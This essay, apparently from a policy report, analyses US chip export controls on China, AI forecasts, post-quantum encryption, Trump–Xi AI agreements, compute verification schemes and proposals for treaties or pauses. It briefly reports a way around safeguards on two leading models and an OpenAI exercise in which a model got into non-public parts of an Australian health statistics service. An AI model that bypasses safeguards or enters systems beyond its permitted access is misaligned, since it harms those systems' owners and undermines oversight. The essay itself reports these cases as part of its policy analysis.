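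Others expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Erdil used the term to mean AI that speeds up its own improvement until it is better than any human expert. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work was 2040. By then China would have had more than a decade to solve its problems with lithography and memory, and a few months' delay in the 2020s would matter little.

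A simple comparison shows what each forecast implies. Let p be the chance that decisive AI arrives while the American chip advantage lasts. Let B be the benefit of tight controls in that case, and C their cost if it arrives later, in lost sales and faster Chinese self-reliance. Tight controls are worth having if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

| Chance of early arrival (p) | How large B must be |
|---|---|
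| 20% (Erdil, before 2029) | More than 4 times C |
| 35% (AI Futures Project, low end, before 2028) | More than about 1.9 times C |
| 65% (AI Futures Project, high end, before 2028) | More than about 0.5 times C |

Someone could accept even Erdil's forecast and still oppose looser controls. People who think the first country with superintelligence could dominate the others would put B far above four times C. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese competitors, takes a similar view and wants Washington to tighten the controls while the American lead lasts.

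Short timelines do not settle the question in favour of tight controls either. Rhodium points out that experts disagree about whether AI that builds its own successors would give the leader a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. If the effects are gradual and Chinese developers can keep learning from released American models, a lead of six to nine months might bring only six to nine months of advantage. B would then be small even if superintelligence arrived in 2027.

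## What has been built in the meantime, 2023 to 2026

A delay of a few months in AI models, or of several years in chips, helps only if people use the time. Supporters of the American controls have named four uses for it: building chip factories at home, preparing defences against what AI can do, learning to make AI systems safe, and negotiating a settlement with China. By December 2026 there had been some progress on all four, though much of the work would have gone ahead without the controls. The settlement, which depends most on China, was the least advanced.

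### Factories, encryption and safety research

President Biden signed the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, in August 2022, two months before the first export controls on AI chips. TSMC began making 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer made there. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan then for advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Subsidies and the surge in AI orders explain these factories better than the controls do, because a ban on selling chips to China doesn't give companies a reason to make them in Arizona.

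Encryption is a better example of a defence that needs time. On 2 December 2026 three American government bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. The three bodies saw no immediate, widespread threat. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that they did not say which methods were weak. The NSA told the owners of classified systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand a future quantum computer.

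That month, McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called preserving the American lead in AI critical. One possible use of the lead is to replace vulnerable encryption. If American models find a weakness first, engineers can start replacing the affected systems before Chinese models find the same flaw. A lead of six to nine months in models would give them a head start of roughly the same length.

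A rule of thumb from the cryptographer Michele Mosca helps to show what such a head start is worth. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. Some secrets will leak if

x + y > z,

because an attacker can record messages now and read them later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, that replacement takes four and that the attacker needs six. The sum is 14, and raising z from 6 to 6.75 with a nine-month lead hardly helps. For the digital signature that proves a software update is genuine, x is close to zero, because nobody needs to keep it secret. There the lead matters if replacement takes between 6 and 6.75 years.

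Engineers have post-quantum methods to switch to only because work on them began early and for a different reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for these methods in 2016, out of concern about quantum computers, and published its first standards in August 2024. A lead of a few months would have been too short for that eight-year process. It can speed up only the last part of the job, by showing which systems to replace first.

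The NSA has also tried a stopgap. Soghoian's update of 7 December cites a Reuters report that the agency had already made the AI companies shut down their research on breaking encryption and had proposed rules for any future work. The obvious purpose of the halt is to give system owners time to switch. But it binds only American companies, so it does not delay a Chinese discovery, and it stops the research that could identify the weakest systems. Soghoian thinks such a ban is unwise and will not work.

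Safety research has grown too, mostly through institutions that have little to do with chips. Britain opened a government AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test leading models, the United States soon followed, and by late 2024 an international network of such institutes had formed, without China. Their testers can find dangerous abilities but cannot yet show that a powerful model is safe. The June 2026 order against Anthropic followed reports of a way around the safeguards on two of the world's most capable models.

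A lead over China helps safety research only if American companies use it to slow down. The chip controls don't reduce competition among those companies, which are much closer to each other than to any Chinese company, so one that slows down for safety may fall behind its American rivals.

### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. In September they agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House announced both. The texts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are almost identical, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese government wrote "AI". The White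 House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

Some commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Almost two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added only that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

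The AI channel has no published equivalent of the agreements that Washington and Moscow made in 1963 and 1971. The June 1963 memorandum, which set up the original hotline, also left "emergency" undefined, but it specified the cable route and the equipment and made each government responsible for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The 1971 agreement required the two governments to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war.

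The missing definition matters because a technical accident can look like an attack. In June 2026, during an internal OpenAI exercise, a model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If an American model did this to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would need to know quickly whether the cause was a company's failed test or a government operation. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond.

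Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the dialogue to do more than give warnings. In a November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would share methods for testing models. He also expected the American side to bring up pre-release checks on advanced systems. China's public summary listed neither subject. The White House also wants to limit the dialogue. Its science and technology director, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

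The announcements from Shenzhen on 19 November sound more ambitious but have less substance. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI, but added that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on a human role in military decisions. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first referred to "any military decisions" and later in the interview to "major" operations. The narrower version would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small attack.

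The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. It does not mention guardrails or military decisions. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their official summaries. The 2026 understanding covers far more weapons, but the public evidence for it is weaker.

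| Item | Written down? | Legally binding? | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Yes, by both governments | No | Yes, they either meet or do not |
| Incident channel | Yes, by both governments | No | It can test the line, but cannot know about incidents that go unreported |
| Minimum guardrails | Only in Trump's remarks | No | No, since nobody has defined them |
| Human role in major military decisions | In Bessent's account, with a general sentence from China | No | No |
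| Trade truce, extended to 10 January 2027 | Yes, in each side's own rules | No, either side can end it | Yes, exporters notice at once |

A promise about human control would be hard to verify, even if it were written into a treaty. From the outside, an attack that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched, and an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds adds little control. To verify the promise, both governments would have to show each other how their command systems work, which military secrecy makes very unlikely.

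The two militaries may get a written text sooner, because the governments agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the Chinese statement gave few details.

### Checking chips and what they compute

Any limit on AI development would require verifying where the chips are and what they are being used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the 2026 paper on the assumptions behind the export controls, sorts the proposed mechanisms by feasibility. Location is the easier of the two to verify. The Chip Security Act relies on timing a chip's replies to a known server. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software to estimate where its chips were.

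The timing is evidence of a chip's location only if that chip sends the reply. Otherwise a smuggler could ship the chip to Shenzhen and leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in its place. The chip therefore has to sign each reply with a secret key that its owner cannot copy. Owners of chips already in use could also refuse to install the necessary software. Location checks will work best on new chips whose buyers have agreed to them and worst on chips already smuggled into China.

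Finding out what a chip computes is harder. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in 2023 that works roughly as follows:

1. During training, each chip occasionally saves a short digital fingerprint of the model's current values.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and code that produced the model.
3. An inspector takes a random sample of chips and collects their fingerprints.
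4. The inspector reruns short stretches of the recorded training and checks that the results match the fingerprints.

A developer who has used some chips for a secret training run has fingerprints that no honest record explains. If a share f of the chips took part and the inspector samples n of them, the chance of picking at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of a data centre's chips are used in a secret run, a random sample of 300 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however large the data centre is. If only 0.1 per cent are used, the chance falls to 26 per cent. Sampling is therefore good at catching large runs, which most treaty designs target.

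Checking an AI company's calculations by repeating them has two serious limits. Chips can produce slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors must allow for small discrepancies without letting a cheat exploit them. Inspectors also need to see the company's code and data, or to trust a sealed computer that checks them. Khrushchev saw on-site inspections as an opening for espionage, and AI companies have at least as much to hide. Seismologists could eventually monitor nuclear test sites from abroad, but inspectors can tell from satellite images only how much power a data centre can use, not whether it is training a new model or running an old one.

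The sample also has to come from a complete list. Estimates of the compute smuggled into China are so uncertain that inspectors would not know how many chips to look for.

### Belfield's chips agreement

Haydn Belfield's September 2024 paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a treaty built on national laws. Each country would first regulate its own largest training runs, those above 10²⁶ operations. Companies would assess the risks before such a run, protect the model from theft, report how they use large data centres and let independent testers examine the model before release. Each duty would start as a requirement to report to the government and could later become a condition for permission.

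An International AI Agency would then check that countries enforce such laws. Belfield has it grow out of the network of safety institutes, starting with joint tests of models and ending with trial inspections of data centres. The Secure Chips Agreement would back up the agency by barring exports of the best chips to any country it had not certified. It would develop in four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique number and an entry in a registry.
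2. Sellers record each change of owner, and auditors check a random sample of chips.
3. Manufacturers build checking features into the chips themselves.
4. The members use the registry and the chips' features to support the agency's inspections.

Belfield argues that this would be easier to police than nuclear trade. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three companies, while each type of dual-use nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A government that refused to join would have few other places to buy.

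Since 2024 the proposal has lost some of what it depended on. Trump revoked Biden's executive order requiring reports on the largest training runs in January 2025. The proposal also relied on American support for an international agency, and Kratsios's statement rules out most of what such an agency would do. China also seems less interested in the chips it would be offered for joining. Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 and thought Beijing was trying to build up its own chip industry. Belfield's sequence leaves agreements with adversaries until the last phase of a separate project, in which the United States and its allies would develop AI together, and by then China might no longer need the chips.

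The case for the design also depends on the best AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that big improvements in algorithms, or in methods for training AI across many small sites, would weaken that case.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* starts from the two powers that Belfield leaves until late. It would work in these steps:

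1. The United States and China form an executive council, which can admit other powers, and recruit as many countries as possible.
2. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
3. Intelligence and police agencies find the existing AI chips, while inspectors track new ones from the factory.
4. Owners move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities.
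5. Members ban research that would make AI more capable in general or defeat the inspections. They check this through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.
6. Members deny chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the treaty, then use sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

The ban would apply to training runs far smaller than those behind the leading models of 2025. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Companies could keep using existing models but could not train a new one with that much computation.

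The research ban, the most unusual step, is a response to better algorithms, which have reduced the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow more capable models every year, and small groups of chips outside the monitored facilities would become dangerous. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated 16-bit speed perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second.

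| Years after the treaty starts | Operations needed to match a 10²⁴ run of year 0 | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |

In the 1990s, officials had to keep raising the supercomputer threshold because ordinary machines caught up with it. The treaty's threshold would have to fall by two-thirds a year unless the research stopped. Even at the start, the same 16 chips could pass the lower limit of 10²² operations in under three weeks without inspectors knowing. The treaty allows for small violations of this kind to prevent large ones.

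As written, the draft comes closer to a durable framework than anything else proposed for AI. It has an aim, inspections and a council that can change the thresholds. It says the limits could end after, for example, safety researchers had built up a record of solving safety problems over several years, but it leaves the exact conditions open. Neither government has consented to it, and its drafters admit that the political will does not exist. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and moving to the full treaty in stages.

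Several technical parts are missing as well. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant monitoring. The drafters estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden research, and interviews are a weak check on what so many people think about. Because the monitored data centres would stay intact, a government that withdrew could quickly resume large-scale training. Destroying the chips and factories would extend the warning time to perhaps a decade, but it would also deprive everyone of the safe uses of AI.

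### Calls for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped.

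The letter was more specific about its purpose than the first chip controls were. It asked developers to write shared safety protocols during the pause, with outside experts to check them, and asked governments for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters and a system of audits. But six months was far too short to do all of this. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021 and passed it in 2024. A pause from March to September 2023 would have ended before the first international AI safety summit that November.

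A short pause in training also delays AI by less than its own length if research and chip purchases continue. If researchers keep improving algorithms at the threefold yearly rate and companies keep doubling their stock of chips each year, they could resume after six months with about 2.4 times (√3 × √2) as much effective computing power as when they stopped. The Soviet Union gained in a similar way from the nuclear test moratorium, when its scientists kept designing weapons they could not yet test.

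By 2026 the debate had moved to pauses with conditions, including conditions for when to resume. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. These conditions avoid an arbitrary end date but set no deadline for the work needed to meet them.

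Another condition is that rivals stop too. The researchers who drafted the treaty estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause with China would last longer, perhaps a couple of years, before a third country caught up. A joint pause protects each side's position only if each can verify that the other has stopped, which requires much of the treaty's inspection system.

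Supporters of a slowdown disagree most about when to start. Dario Amodei thinks 2023 was too early because the models were still too weak to be worth studying. The treaty's drafters reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and that governments must halt development before there is clear evidence of danger, because by then the dangerous model will already exist. Amodei's argument is strong for 2023 but weakens each year as models improve.

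### Do the controls help or replace a settlement?

China had offered no limits on its own AI in return for lifting the controls, although the most hopeful case for the controls is that it will accept limits to have them lifted. China does face some pressure to prevent more controls. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in November that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Xi's officials should negotiate "night and day", according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). But the incident channel and the understanding on military decisions look more like results of a shared interest in avoiding accidents than concessions won through the chip controls. The channel came in September, before the November rule, and Bessent described the understanding as separate from the competition over AI.

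Chatham House argues that the controls are poor leverage because their effect on China is already weakening. Defenders of using them as leverage can answer that this is a reason to bargain soon, while Huawei still makes few chips. So far Washington has made concessions on chip licences and controls in exchange for rare earths, a share of Nvidia's revenue and reduced trade tensions, which leaves it less to offer for an agreement on AI.

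Anthropic, in its paper on 2028, argues instead that the controls protect a lead that will let democracies set the rules for advanced AI. The company has a commercial interest in holding back its Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong. A larger problem is that the US government, which holds the lead, does not want many rules. In Shenzhen, Trump said he "won't allow" strong regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Euronews contrasts the two approaches in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A later president could still set rules, but only if the lead lasts that long.

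Graylin and Rosenwasser think denial makes rivals develop faster and destroys the trust that a settlement needs. The evidence on speed is mixed, since Huawei has gained customers while making fewer and worse chips than it could with foreign tools. On trust, their opponents can point out that Xi received Trump warmly three days after Washington announced the November rule, but talking about risks takes much less trust than admitting inspectors. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the same rule, and a government that expects another restriction at any time has reason to hide its chips rather than register them.

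Other critics complain that the controls have replaced a strategy. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) argues that Washington is rushing to plug the most visible leak while leaving a deeper competitiveness problem unsolved. Chatham House and the Foreign Policy Research Institute have made related points about bargaining and neglected work at home. The usual reply is that a government can do both, and the CHIPS Act and the post-quantum standards show that it can. But neither began as a way to use the time the chip controls would gain. Diplomacy most obviously needed a plan, yet the AI dialogue did not begin until the controls were almost four years old.

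### Chinese views

Beijing objects to the controls but says it wants international rules. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to keep other countries from developing AI. It also called for AI to remain under human control, a call Xi repeated in Shenzhen. In July 2025 the government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters. American sceptics see these proposals as a way to gain influence among developing countries and weaken the controls. That is probably part of the motive, but China may still care about accidents with its own models.

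Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, thought the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", and so less dependent on the two leaders.

Chinese scientists have been more specific than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Western colleagues in proposing red lines for AI. The red lines would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without explicit human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, or carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own. These limits concern what a model does, so inspectors could test models for compliance without counting every chip. But the inspectors would need access to the models, and China's official proposals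 do not include access for foreign inspectors to its laboratories or data centres.
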